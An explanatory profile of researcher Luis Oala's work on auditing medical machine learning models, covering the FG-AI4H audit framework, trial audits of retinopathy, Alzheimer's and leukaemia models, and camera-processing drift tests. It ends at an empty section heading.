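# Luis Oala on machine learning reliability, testing standards and data quality

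## Who Luis Oala is and why he argues for auditing

Luis Oala is a machine learning researcher who works on how to test models and on the data those tests depend on. Machine learning means building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, developers show thousands of labelled images of blood cells to a program, which adjusts its internal numbers until it labels new images well. Much of Oala's work concerns medicine, where a wrong label can mean a missed disease. He repeatedly complains that a model's test score means little to a hospital unless someone knows where the test data came from and what procedure the testers followed.

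According to HIIG's *Luis Oala* page, he took a BA in liberal arts and sciences at University College Maastricht and was a student assistant at HIIG, the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. He later became a PhD researcher in Wojciech Samek's artificial intelligence department at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), also in Berlin. His personal page gave the aim of his work there as "methods, standards and software for AI auditing", so that people could eventually rely on AI even in medicine. HHI suited this work because its executive director, Thomas Wiegand, also chaired the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H), which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization had set up in 2018. In January 2020 Fraunhofer HHI (2020) hosted a two-day workshop for the group's experts on data quality and model testing,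 and ITU's *Summary* (2020) of the workshop lists Oala as the first contact. He co-chaired the working group on data and AI assessment methods, which had more than 30 contributors. A later ITU report, *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, lists him as the working group's vice-chair and Pat Baird of Philips as its chair.

By the time of that report he had moved to Dotphoton, an imaging company, as head of machine learning. He also helped build a research community around data-centric machine learning, which studies and improves datasets as well as algorithms. In a talk at Microsoft Research, *A Fever Dream of Machine Learning Framework Composability*, he drew on that experience to discuss how the parts of machine learning systems, from data formats to community norms, could fit together. His latest affiliation is Brickroad, as given in *A Sustainable AI Economy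 Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI companies pay for data.

Almost everything he has published is co-authored, and in machine learning the first author usually does most of the work. By that convention, and by the author order on dblp's *Luis Oala* page, he led the 2020 trial audits of medical models (15 authors) and the 2023 study of dataset drift in camera images (13 authors). He is also the first of 38 authors on the report on data-centric research in *DMLR* (Oala, Maskey and colleagues, 2024). He and Ruoxi Jia share equal credit on the data deals paper, which has seven authors, so he co-led it.

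His part in the safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and university consortium, was much smaller. Another bibliography page, also titled *Luis Oala*, includes two versions of it among his papers, each with dozens of co-authors, so readers shouldn't take the benchmark's design as his personal view. The papers he led also call for some caution, because a text signed by 38 people reflects what all of them could accept, not necessarily exactly what its first author thinks.

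### What a test score measures

Developers build a model from *training data* and then check it on *test data*, examples kept out of training. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The score is often just the share of items the model gets right.

A hypothetical model sorts white blood cells in microscope images. It gets 98% right on images from camera A and 70% right on images from camera B. The developer tests it on 900 images from camera A and 100 from camera B. It gets 952 right (882 plus 70), so the developer reports 95.2% accuracy. That figure is correct, but a clinic that owns only camera B will get 70%.

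More test data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The margin of error on 1,000 images is about 1.3 percentage points either way, and with 100,000 images it would shrink to about 0.13. But that margin covers only chance in which images landed in the test set, not the effect of a change of camera. A score estimates how the model does on data like the test data, and the difficulty is knowing whether new data is similar enough for the estimate to hold.

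*Dataset drift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. If the training images had the same nine-to-one mix of cameras as the test images, the camera-B clinic is an example of drift. A new scanner or a different patient population can also cause drift, and it can develop gradually over years at a single hospital.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but in a 2021 workshop paper Kurt Willis and Oala pointed out that changing medical software after release can jeopardize its safety certification. They proposed leaving the model unchanged and converting the incoming data to resemble the data it was trained on. They tested this on two standard research collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, which are far removed from hospital data. Still, the paper gives a reason to consider drift before release,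 since retraining may no longer be an option afterwards.

### The 2021 editorial

Oala makes his fullest general case for auditing in *Machine Learning for Health* (Oala, Murchison and colleagues, 2021), an editorial that introduced a special issue on the subject in the *Journal of Medical Systems*. He is the first of its 39 authors. He and his co-authors begin with hospitals' slow adoption of machine learning tools, which they blame on approval processes that may not account for the particular ways such tools fail.

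They list several of these failures. A change to an image that would make no difference to a human expert can completely alter a model's output. Performance estimates often don't hold for the varied data of real use, as in the camera problem. A model can also reach its answers by rules that nobody would expect. Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's body language. And a model may give badly calibrated statements of confidence, or none at all. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

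Oala had worked on that last failure himself. With Cosmas Heiß and others he developed the *interval neural network*, a method for flagging possible errors in models that reconstruct images, such as CT scans, from raw measurements. An ordinary network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers. The interval version replaces those numbers with ranges and carries the ranges through the calculation, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each output. A wide gap between the bounds is a sign that the output may be wrong. Developers can add the method to a network they have already trained. According to the abstracts in Oala's publication list, it improved the detection of failures in four of five experiments in a 2020 workshop version. In the 2021 journal version, on human CT scans, it beat the comparison methods on every kind of failure the team considered. The method helps users spot possible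 errors in individual outputs, while the editorial addresses whether the tool producing those outputs should be used in the clinic at all.

The editorial contains no experiments. Its evidence for the failures comes from the papers it cites, and for most of the failures that literature is solid. The claim that these failures slow adoption has weaker support. The authors say only that approval processes "may not" account for these risks, and they don't weigh other causes, such as cost or doctors' habits. Their claim that a good score does not automatically make a tool useful to doctors is better supported. Their examples are large projects on diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by diabetes) and Covid-19 diagnosis, though they mention both only in passing.

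Their remedy is the audit, which they define as a detailed assessment of a tool at one or more stages of its life: planning, development, validation and, if the tool is deployed, deployment. Auditors can use one to anticipate problems, monitor a tool in operation or review what happened. An audit should produce a comprehensive report in a standard format that sets out the tool's strengths and limitations for everyone with a stake in it. The requirements depend on the technology and its intended use, and they cover three dimensions.

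*Technical validation* is closest to what machine learning researchers already do. The auditors measure how often the model is right, how well it withstands changes in its input, whether it does worse for some groups of people, and how it expresses uncertainty. They also check whether there are enough cases, whether the labels are correct, and whether the test data match the data in use. Oala and colleagues say that poor statistical analysis of the results is a common pitfall, in companies as well as in research.

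*Clinical evaluation* tests whether the tool benefits anyone. A cell classifier could be right 98% of the time and still save no work if a technician rechecks every cell. So the auditors look at where the tool fits in a patient's care, whether using it is worth the cost and whether its output is medically meaningful. They also check that the patients in the training and test data resemble the patients the tool is meant for.

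*Regulatory assessment* means checking the tool against the rules that apply to it. These include many European and American laws on medical devices, international standards on software, usability and risk management, and guidelines from regulators. FG-AI4H turned much of this material into a checklist that covers the whole life of a product. Christian Johner is the checklist's first author, and Oala is third of 15.

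A tool can do well on one of these dimensions and badly on another, and few people know enough to judge all of them. Oala and colleagues therefore want audit teams that have expertise in every dimension and can reconcile the requirements of different disciplines.

They envisage audits by an independent body, for example one that a government appoints. Independence would help because even an honest developer could choose badly without noticing, as the developer who chose the mix of cameras in the invented example could have done. This is the least developed part of the proposal, though. They note that audit software has to protect company secrets and patient data, but they don't explain who would pay the body, how it would get access to a company's model or what would happen after a damning report. FG-AI4H didn't settle whether any requirements would be binding either. Its guidance on evaluation,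 ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), includes a note that the document is informative and that mandatory provisions are outside its scope.

Manufacturers and researchers could also use the same methods for internal quality control of their own tools. This needs no new institution, and the people who built a model know its training data best and can still change the model. But they have a conflict of interest, because they want it to pass. To make such checks easier, Oala and colleagues were building an online platform that runs automatic tests, has users fill in a standard questionnaire and combines both in a report card. The common format helps a little with the conflict of interest, because a missing answer is easier to spot on a form than in a brochure.

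### The obstacles the authors admit

The first problem Oala and colleagues raise for technical validation is missing metadata, meaning information about the data, such as which device took an image and with what settings. In the two-camera example, if the image files don't record the camera, an auditor sees 952 correct answers out of 1,000 but can't tell that accuracy was 98% for one camera and 70% for the other. Oala and colleagues recommend identifying the relevant information and recording it routinely during data collection. This is sensible, and probably cheap compared with collecting the medical data itself. But it helps less with existing archives, and it catches only the factors that somebody thought to record.

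Labels pose a related difficulty. To judge whether an answer is right, auditors need a correct answer to compare it with, and in medicine that usually comes from experts, who can disagree. The authors ask for agreement on clear and clinically useful ways to produce these reference labels. They also want better rules for monitoring a tool after its release, since the patients may differ from those in the training data and diagnostic guidelines change.

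Professional auditors also have limited hours and budgets, and someone has to work out which of the many rules apply to each tool. This pressure is likely to grow because regulators have begun to accept plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its software in advance. Oala and colleagues expect such plans to bring faster updates and potentially more frequent audits. The FG-AI4H checklist already marks the items to put first when time is short. For later versions, Oala and colleagues want checklists that auditors can narrow to the case at hand, standard minimum test cases and automatically written reports.

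These measures would help, but they conflict with the rest of the argument for auditing, which is that models fail in odd, specific ways that a general score hides. Finding such failures takes patient work on the particular tool, and a shorter checklist makes auditors more likely to skip the test that would have found one. Nobody can work out how much an audit can leave out and still be worth doing without trying it in practice. Oala and colleagues make the same point about audit procedures in general, saying that people have to try out drafts on real tools, in what they call trial audits. Oala and 14 co-authors had already done this in 2020, with three medical models.

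## Trial audits of three medical models

Oala, Fehr and colleagues open *ML4H Auditing* (2020) with what they call the "paper-to-practice gap" in machine learning for health (ML4H). By 2020 several bodies, including FG-AI4H, had written guidelines for assessing medical AI, but the team knew of nobody who had applied one to existing tools. In a talk on the paper that December, Oala and colleagues also described a "process vacuum", in which the people who write guidelines get no feedback from their use.

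Oala and his colleagues tried FG-AI4H's draft procedure on three models. They chose the models after a call for participation, looking for developers who could share both the model and test data. This made the trial possible, but they did not test the procedure with developers who needed to keep either confidential.

### The procedure

The procedure has four steps: transmit, understand, audit and report. The model's owner first hands over the model and data. The auditors, whom the paper calls test engineers, then study them with the help of a questionnaire that the owner fills in. It covers intended use, data, legal and ethical matters, evaluation and known limits. Owners took between half an hour and two hours to complete it, and told the auditors that it made them look harder at their own weak points. The technical tests follow, and the last step is a report in a standard template.

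To look for bias, the auditors used Aequitas, an open-source program that compares a model's mistakes across groups of people. They focused mainly on two measures. The *false negative rate* is the share of ill people whom the model calls healthy, and the *false omission rate* is the share of people called healthy who are actually ill. Aequitas divides each group's rate by that of a reference group, here the largest one, to get the *disparity*. It labels a disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 fair and any other unfair.

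To assess interpretability, or insight into why a model gives its answers, the auditors used programs that show which parts of an image or which measurements mattered most. Thousands of these explanations are too many to review individually, so the auditors used a computer to group similar ones and examined typical examples with the owners. To test robustness, they altered the inputs, for example with blur or noise, and counted how many more mistakes the model made.

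### Diabetic retinopathy

The retinopathy model is a neural network that sorts photographs of the retina into normal and diseased. It was right on 89.5% of 848 test images, half of them from people with the disease. According to the questionnaire, its purpose was to help detect the disease early in primary care. The auditors objected that this sorting doesn't achieve that.

An appendix makes the mismatch look worse. Ophthalmologists had graded the disease as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, but for the two-way version the developers grouped mild cases with normal ones as "no retinopathy". A model that learned those labels perfectly would miss every mild case. The grouping does make sense for another goal in the same appendix, finding patients who need a referral, so the 89.5% may be a fair measure of how well the model does that.

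The auditors' test images appear to be the same ones the developers used for validation, though the auditors don't mention this. The report card says the developers split 4,240 images into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and 20% of 4,240 is exactly 848, the size of the test set. If the images are the same, the 89.5% is probably a little high, because developers make choices that improve the validation score while they build a model.

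The bias test produced both useful warnings and noise. Among the 36 people aged 70 or over, the false omission rate was 0.29, against 0.08 for people in their fifties. Oala and colleagues suggest that the small number of older people could be the reason and ask for further analysis. Aequitas also flagged the six people who had had diabetes for 30 years or more, although the model had made no mistakes on them. Their disparity was 0, below the threshold of 0.8, so the program labelled the result unfair. The rule does not account for group size or for whether a group does better or worse than the others.

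Some of the group labels were doubtful too. The records gave a diabetes duration of zero years for 63.4% of the people, and the auditors couldn't find out whether these people had diabetes. The auditors asked the owners to record where patients went for care and which camera each site used, since a model can pick up traces of the camera instead of signs of the disease.

The explanation maps, which mark important image areas, were too noisy for the auditors to group. The auditors took the noise as a sign that the model ignored relevant features such as arteries. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the noise can also come from the method used to draw the maps, although two other methods produced noisy maps too.

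### Alzheimer's disease

Neuroscientists in Switzerland built the Alzheimer's model for clinical diagnosis. It used a person's age, gender and brain measurements from MRI scans. The two research datasets that the auditors could see, ADNI and EDSD, held 2,254 records, but the owners had left out 1,472 of them (65.3%). These belonged to people with mild cognitive impairment or another status that was neither "normal" nor "Alzheimer's". The owners hadn't mentioned this exclusion in the questionnaire.

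The model only had to separate clear cases from healthy people, while a neurologist also sees many patients in between. This is probably the most important finding of the three audits. The model's owners were already working on a version that included mild impairment, and it performed significantly worse.

The owners had also not set aside any test data, so the auditors retrained the model on 586 of the remaining 782 records and tested it on the other 196. It was right on 80.6% of them. The audit therefore tested a substitute for the owners' model, which had also been trained on records from three European hospitals that the auditors could not access under data protection rules.

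The model's false negative rate, the share of Alzheimer's patients it missed, was 0.15 on the ADNI records and 0.31 on the EDSD records. The ratio of the unrounded rates is 2.05, far above the limit of 1.25, so Aequitas classified the difference as unfair.

This result depends on a small number of patients. The published rates imply that the model missed 9 of 59 Alzheimer's patients in ADNI and 10 of 32 in EDSD. With four fewer misses in EDSD, the disparity would have been 1.23, and Aequitas would have classified the result as fair.

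The paper's margins of error for the false negative rates are too narrow. They run from 0.09 to 0.22 for ADNI and from 0.20 to 0.42 for EDSD, which is what the usual formula gives when everyone in each dataset is counted. But only ill people can be false negatives. Counting only the 59 patients in ADNI and the 32 in EDSD widens the ranges to about 0.06 to 0.24 and 0.15 to 0.47. These ranges overlap a good deal, so chance could explain the gap between the datasets, though the gap is still large enough to justify a test on more patients. The evidence for the flag on people in their fifties is weaker still, because that group had only seven members. Four of them were ill, and the model missed two.

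The explanations were more reassuring for this model. The auditors looked for simple rules that determine its answer in typical cases, and every rule they found involved the entorhinal area, a brain region that Alzheimer's damages early. None of the rules depended on age or gender.

### Leukaemia

The leukaemia model sorts images of single white blood cells into 15 types to help staff who otherwise classify and count the cells by eye. A German team had developed it with 18,365 images from 200 people at one Munich hospital, half of them leukaemia patients. The team hadn't yet tested it on images from elsewhere and described it as suitable for research only.

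The auditors couldn't run the bias test because the images came without metadata such as age or gender. The paper reports no indication that such variables affected the model, but this is worth very little because nobody could have seen an indication without the metadata.

The model also depended on an old version of a programming library, and only one of the explanation methods still worked with that version. The results from that method were encouraging. In the two misclassified images that the paper shows, the model relied on the white cell rather than the red cells and background around it.

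### The robustness score

To measure robustness, the auditors started from the benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to ordinary photographs, each at five strengths. The main score adds up a model's error rates at the five strengths and divides the total by the same total for AlexNet, an older image classifier. The division adjusts for some kinds of damage being harder to handle than others. A relative version first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images.

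The auditors kept that subtraction but changed the divisor. They used three strengths and divided by the tested model's own errors:

score = (sum of the three error rates − 3 × clean error rate) / sum of the three error rates

A lower score is supposed to mean a more robust model. For the retinopathy model, the error rates under simulated frost add up to 2.9643, and the clean error rate is 0.2232. Three times the clean rate is 0.6696, so the score is (2.9643 − 0.6696) / 2.9643, or 0.774. Roughly 77% of the errors under frost were in addition to those the model made anyway.

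Oala and colleagues explain that they had a black-box model and test data, but no baseline to compare the model with. They still call the average of their scores the "mean corruption error", although it isn't comparable with the measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich call by that name.

The new divisor also favors models that already had high error rates. Suppose model A's error rate rises from 5% to 20% at every strength and model B's from 20% to 40%. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.50, so B looks more robust, even though it lost more accuracy than A and ends up with twice as many errors. With a shared baseline, A would do better on both of the original measures. The auditors could have avoided the problem without a second model, since Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong.

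Dividing the published sums by three gives the average share of images that each model got wrong.

| Change to the image | Retinopathy model | Leukaemia model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Elastic distortion | 24% | 26% |
| Pixelation | 36% | 29% |
| Brightness | 49% | 89% |
| JPEG compression | 82% | 31% |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 73% |
| Frost | 99% | 80% |

The paper describes the retinopathy and leukaemia models as more robust than these figures suggest. It says the retinopathy model has "high robustness" to brightness changes, but those changes made it wrong on about half the images. It calls the leukaemia model robust against most changes, but the average error rate was above 70% for 10 of the 16. The model's owner considered five of the 16 unrealistic, but even without those, the average error rate was above 70% for six of the remaining 11.

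The brightness result for leukaemia is also odd because it was the same at all three strengths. The model classified 53 of 73 images correctly before the change in brightness and 8 after it. A real weakness would normally get worse as the change gets stronger, so the test may have been faulty. An appendix warns that the model is sensitive to brightness but doesn't discuss this pattern.

The frost result for the retinopathy model, a 99% error rate, is even harder to interpret. Half of the test set is ill and half is healthy, so a model that always gave the same answer would be wrong only 50% of the time. The most likely explanation, found in the same appendix, is that the auditors counted the answer "non-gradable" as a mistake. The model often gave this answer under heavy noise. It means that the picture is too poor for a diagnosis, which may well be the right answer for a badly damaged picture.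 The extra category might also help explain why the error rate on clean pictures is 22% in this test but only 10.5% in the overall results, a difference that Oala and colleagues don't explain.

The owner said that effects such as frost on the camera don't occur in ophthalmology, and the paper calls them unsuitable for medicine. The researchers would have preferred realistic faults, such as the changes in an ageing blood sample, but there was no standard way to simulate them. Oala later took up this problem in experiments with camera data.

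The auditors tested the Alzheimer's model by adding noise to the table of measurements. Its average score across eight tests was 0.18, compared with 0.63 for the retinopathy model (lower is better). Five of the eight tests changed only age or gender, which hardly affected the answers and so brought the average down. The three that altered the brain measurements averaged 0.43.

### What the audits left out

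Nobody tested whether any of the three models helps patients or doctors, which would take clinical studies. The auditors didn't test how well the models work in new settings either. FG-AI4H's framework also recommends an analysis of data quality, but that requires raw images and the auditors had none.

These audits were also not independent. Arun Shroff, one of the authors, lists his affiliation as xtend.ai, the company named on the report card as the developer of the retinopathy model. Christian Matek is the first author of the original paper on the leukaemia model. Ferath Kherif works at a neuroimaging laboratory in Lausanne, so he very likely belongs to the Swiss group that developed the Alzheimer's model. In their 2021 editorial, Oala and colleagues call for an independent body to do this work, but these audits can't show how audits by such a body would go.

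To its credit, the paper still reports unflattering results about all three models. The owners' involvement is more apparent in the report card for the retinopathy model. The card states that the relevant subgroups were represented in the test data, although one consisted of six people. It also states that the model performs about as well as a clinician, but the paper notes that details of that comparison are unknown. The card's entry for possible harms reads "TBD".

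The best-supported findings required almost no statistics. The auditors compared each model's intended use with the data and labels behind it, and found that two of the three models performed an easier task than doctors would need them to. The fairness flags and robustness scores are much less reliable, though they look more rigorous.

### The 2022 survey

Two years later, Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) assessed three commercial tools in a trial described in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*. Oala is the third of eight authors. Two of the tools look for cancer, one in tissue images and one in X-rays, and the third checks on X-rays whether a breathing or feeding tube is in the right place. The assessors did not run any of the tools. The developers answered 78 questions, and the assessors followed up with a call.

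The assessors gave 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of 67 answers, depending on how much information it contained. The tools scored 59%, 67% and 67% for transparency. On a subset of 42 questions, which also asked whether the answers met ethical guidelines, they scored between 49% and 64%.

Business secrecy was a major obstacle. The X-ray cancer tool was already on the market, but its maker wouldn't disclose where the training data came from or how many images there were. In other cases the developers didn't know themselves, because they had bought or downloaded the data. The developer of the tube-checking tool listed no limitations in the survey, but explained on the phone that one of the tool's outputs was too unreliable to use and that nobody had tested the tool on children.

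An honest "no" to a question such as whether the company had considered ethical guidelines earned zero points for transparency, the same as a refusal to answer, so the scores don't distinguish between what a company hides and what it hasn't done. Fehr and colleagues also admit that they had no way to check whether the answers were true. The 2020 auditors could at least catch an omission like the 1,472 missing records, because they had data to compare with the questionnaire.

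Fehr later worked without Oala on *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024), which used an adapted version of the survey to score the public documents on 14 radiology products already certified for sale in Europe. The median score was 29.1%, and the highest was 60.9%. Only five products had any public information on where the training data came from. The questions differ from those of 2022, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a hospital that relies on public documents evidently learns very little about these products.

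### The framework after 2023

Oala edited the methods guide that the 2020 audits had followed, but FG-AI4H never approved it. ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S)* (2023) lists it among the documents to be archived, a step reserved for work that hadn't matured enough. The group did approve its regulatory checklist, a guide to clinical evaluation and a separate specification for technical tests. The online assessment platform was still unfinished because the developers had yet to build an example benchmark or decide how to supply it with test data. According to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"* page, the group closed on 30 September 2023, having completed 36 documents. Its work passed to the Global Initiative on AI for Health, run by WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The initiative held its second meeting in Singapore in March 2025,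 according to WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* page.

The number of guidelines for health AI has kept growing since then. A scoping review from March 2026, *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, draws on many of them and calls auditing a critical mechanism for accountability. In the same month, Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026) added a framework covering bias, explanations and regulatory compliance in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, from February 2026, proposes a public scorecard for each tool, listing its accuracy relative to clinicians, the make-up of its training data, its known limitations and the date of its last independent audit. It also suggests that independent clinics test the same model on their own patients.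 These are still proposals, and the complaint Oala and his co-authors made in 2020 also applies to them.

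## Testing image models with controlled camera data

The 2020 auditors had only finished pictures for their image tests, but Oala's next large project started from the camera. He announced it on his homepage in August 2021 as "Lens to Logit", a framework for "camera hardware-drift". It became *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Oala and Marco Aversa, who share equal credit for the paper, and their 11 co-authors propose describing in code how a camera makes a picture, then changing that code to see when a model fails.

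### How a camera makes a picture

A camera sensor measures how much light hits each pixel. To record color, most cameras have a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters over the sensor, so each pixel measures only one of the three colors. The raw image looks like a grey picture with a fine grid on it. Software then turns it into an ordinary picture, and Oala and colleagues model this in seven steps:

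1. Black level correction subtracts the small signal that the sensor gives even in the dark.
2. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colors at each pixel from the pixels around it.
3. White balance scales the three colors so that the lighting looks neutral.
4. Color correction mixes the three colors according to a table of nine numbers.
5. Sharpening makes edges crisper.
6. Denoising smooths out speckle, some of which comes from the sharpening.
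7. Gamma correction adjusts brightness by raising each pixel value to the power 1/γ.

Manufacturers use different methods and settings for these steps, so two microscopes can produce different images from identical readings. For example, gamma correction turns a pixel value of 0.25 into 0.53 if γ is 2.2, but into 0.46 if γ is 1.8. This difference might change a task model's output, even though it would hardly matter to a person.

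In the paper's notation, x_RAW is the raw reading, Φ_Proc is the whole chain of processing steps and v is the finished picture:

v = Φ_Proc(x_RAW)

Φ_Proc is the data model. The task model receives v and gives the answer, such as the type of cell.

This allows an exact definition of drift. Let V be the pictures that one lab's processing produces, Y the correct labels, and Ṽ the pictures that a different processing chain, Φ̃_Proc, makes from the same readings. Drift occurs when (Ṽ, Y) has a different probability distribution from (V, Y). This is much narrower than the usual meaning of drift, but a tester who changes only Φ_Proc knows what caused any drop in the score.

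### Three ways to test for drift

Most researchers test models by altering finished pictures, for example by adding noise, which Oala and colleagues call *augmentation testing*. The Common Corruptions benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which the 2020 auditors adapted, works this way. The method is quick and takes few resources, but it adds noise after the camera's processing, whereas much of the noise in a real camera arises at the sensor. Demosaicing then spreads that noise to neighboring pixels, sharpening strengthens it and denoising smooths it. Noise added at the end skips these steps, so the result may be a picture that no camera would produce. Oala and colleagues call a test picture *physically faithful* only if the processing chain under test could have made it from some raw sensor reading.

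*Catalogue testing* uses pictures collected from other real cameras. The pictures are physically faithful, but collecting them takes time and money, and testers can't vary them afterwards.

Real cameras don't guarantee a meaningful test either, as Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) found in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. They studied a benchmark whose makers had printed standard images and photographed the prints under different lighting. They repeated the procedure on 20 of the same images with four combinations of print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, average accuracy was 28% on the original benchmark's photographs and between 54% and 88% on the new ones. Lens, a method that picks exposure settings to suit the task model, had beaten automatic exposure by about 21 percentage points on the original photographs,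 but it did slightly worse than automatic exposure on all four new sets.

The third option is to simulate the processing by running one set of raw readings through many versions of Φ_Proc. This takes little effort and keeps the pictures physically faithful. Oala and colleagues say it can save days or even weeks of collecting images. However, the tester needs the raw readings and has to know how the other lab's camera processes them.

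### The experiment

The team made two datasets. One has 940 images of single white blood cells from healthy people, which a specialist sorted into nine classes. The raw cell images are partly simulated, because the microscope photographed the cells through three color filters in turn and the team then discarded pixels to imitate an ordinary color camera. The other has 548 drone images in which the task model has to mark the cars. These images are tiles cut from 12 photographs, and the team split the tiles at random, so tiles from the same photograph almost certainly ended up in both the training and the test data. The drone scores are therefore little evidence of how the model would do on images of a different town.

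Combining three demosaicing, two sharpening and two denoising methods gives twelve processing pipelines. For each task, the team trained one model per pipeline and tested it on pictures from all twelve. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and uses each part once as the test set. They then tested the same models on Common Corruptions at medium strength.

The score is accuracy for the cells and *intersection over union* (IoU) for the drones. IoU is the area where the model's marking overlaps the real cars, divided by the total area that either covers, so a perfect marking scores 1.

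| Test pictures | Cells (accuracy) | Drones (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Same processing as in training | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Simulated changes in processing | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Common Corruptions | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Performance dropped about 13 times as much under Common Corruptions as under simulated processing for the cell models, and about four times as much for the drone models. Only one of the twelve pipelines seriously degraded the cell models' performance.

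The two tests also ranked the models differently. None of the top three cell models under simulated processing were in the top three under Common Corruptions. Among the drone models, one model was in both top threes. Oala and colleagues conclude that physically unfaithful tests can lead developers to choose the wrong model.

### Is the comparison fair?

Oala and colleagues admit that a direct "apple-to-apple comparison is impossible". They tried to make it fair by leaving out corruptions such as fog and snow, which are unrelated to a camera's processing. But the ten they kept include zoom blur and elastic distortion, which warps the picture. Four others add noise, while the twelve pipelines all start from the same readings, including the same sensor noise. The experiment therefore compares added noise and warping with a change of software, and unsurprisingly the software change did less harm.

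The simulated changes were also mild. The team kept black level, white balance, color correction and gamma constant across all twelve pipelines, although real microscopes can differ in these too. They didn't check the simulation against pictures from a second real microscope, which would have been the most convincing test. The 0.80 shows that the cell models performed well across these twelve pipelines, but it isn't a forecast of how they would perform in another lab.

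The evidence that the two tests rank models differently is weaker than it appears. The twelve cell models had the same architecture and differed only in how their training pictures were processed. Their average scores ran from 0.79 to 0.83 under simulated processing and from 0.58 to 0.63 under Common Corruptions, so small random differences could easily reorder them. If both rankings were random, their top-three lists would share no models 38% of the time and exactly one model 49% of the time. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the published rankings is only about 0.12 for cells and 0.24 for drones (1 would mean identical order). These low correlations fit the paper's conclusion, but the cell result would also fit twelve models that are about equally good. The drone models differ more, especially under Common Corruptions (0.46 to 0.60), so their rankings deserve somewhat more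 trust.

Later evidence on artificial damage is mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every part of a street scene. They compared scores under Common Corruptions with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The overall correlation was 0.759, and they concluded that artificial damage is a reliable stand-in for real conditions. This is evidence against Oala's position, at least for choosing between driving models. However, some models are better than others at everything, which would produce part of this correlation regardless of the test images. The correlation was also weak for some conditions. It was 0.867 for snow, but 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

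For blood cells, the newer evidence is closer to Oala's view. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) fitted a simple classifier to each of 15 pretrained image models using one public dataset of white blood cells, then tested them on three others. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives every cell type equal weight and has a maximum of 1. All 15 models scored at least 0.98 on held-out images from the first dataset. On the other datasets, the scores fell by between 34% and 72%, and the best model on the first dataset dropped to tenth place on one of them. Artificial changes to the stain did not reproduce this failure. One family of models was barely affected by those changes but still did badly on images from a different scanner.

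Artificial damage was a misleading guide in both studies: it lowered scores far more than a change of processing did in Oala's experiment, but far less than a change of lab did in Sharma and Tapadiva's. Sharma and Tapadiva also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the architecture that Oala's team used for cells. Its score fell from 0.908 to between 0.096 and 0.584 on the other datasets. These datasets differ in scanner, staining and preparation all at once, so nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed. But the losses are much larger than the drop from 0.82 to 0.80 in Oala's experiment, which suggests that the twelve pipelines cover only a small part of what changes between labs.

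Researchers still test models on artificially damaged images. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, *WBCBench 2026*, with 55,012 white blood cell images, and 101 teams submitted valid results. All the images came from one institution, and the organizers imitated other scanners by adding noise, blur and lighting changes to finished images. The teams also received damaged images for training, so the competition mostly measured how well models handle the kinds of damage they were trained on.

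### Finding the settings that break a model

Oala and colleagues call the twelve-pipeline test *drift synthesis*. Their second method, *drift forensics*, searches for camera settings that would make a given task model fail. It needs a version of Φ_Proc in which every step is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a tiny change in any setting would affect the task model's error. The computer then keeps the task model fixed and adjusts the settings to make this quantity as small as possible:

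λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − L(Ṽ, Y)

V stands for the pictures made with the original settings and Ṽ for those made with the altered ones. The first term measures how much the pictures have changed. The loss L measures how wrong the task model is on the altered pictures. Because of the minus sign, the search favors a large error from a small change. The number λ sets the balance between the two. If it is very large, the search barely changes the pictures, and if it is zero, only the error counts.

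Of the single processing steps, black level correction and denoising could harm the cell model's accuracy most. The size of the visible change did not reliably predict the harm. At one point in the comparison, changes to the blur settings altered the pictures almost twice as much as changes to the black level, but reduced accuracy by about a third less. The first experiment did not test the effect of black level, because all twelve pipelines used the same one.

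Oala and colleagues imagine a developer who licenses a model to a hospital along with a list of the camera settings that must not change. Such a list would state the model's intended use much more precisely than the questionnaires in the 2020 audits. It would be valuable, but the search may miss harmful settings, so a setting absent from the list isn't necessarily safe. The search can also use almost any numbers for the steps, including ones that no manufacturer would use, and λ limits only how much the picture changes. A developer would still need to find out which settings real cameras have.

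### Letting the model adjust the camera

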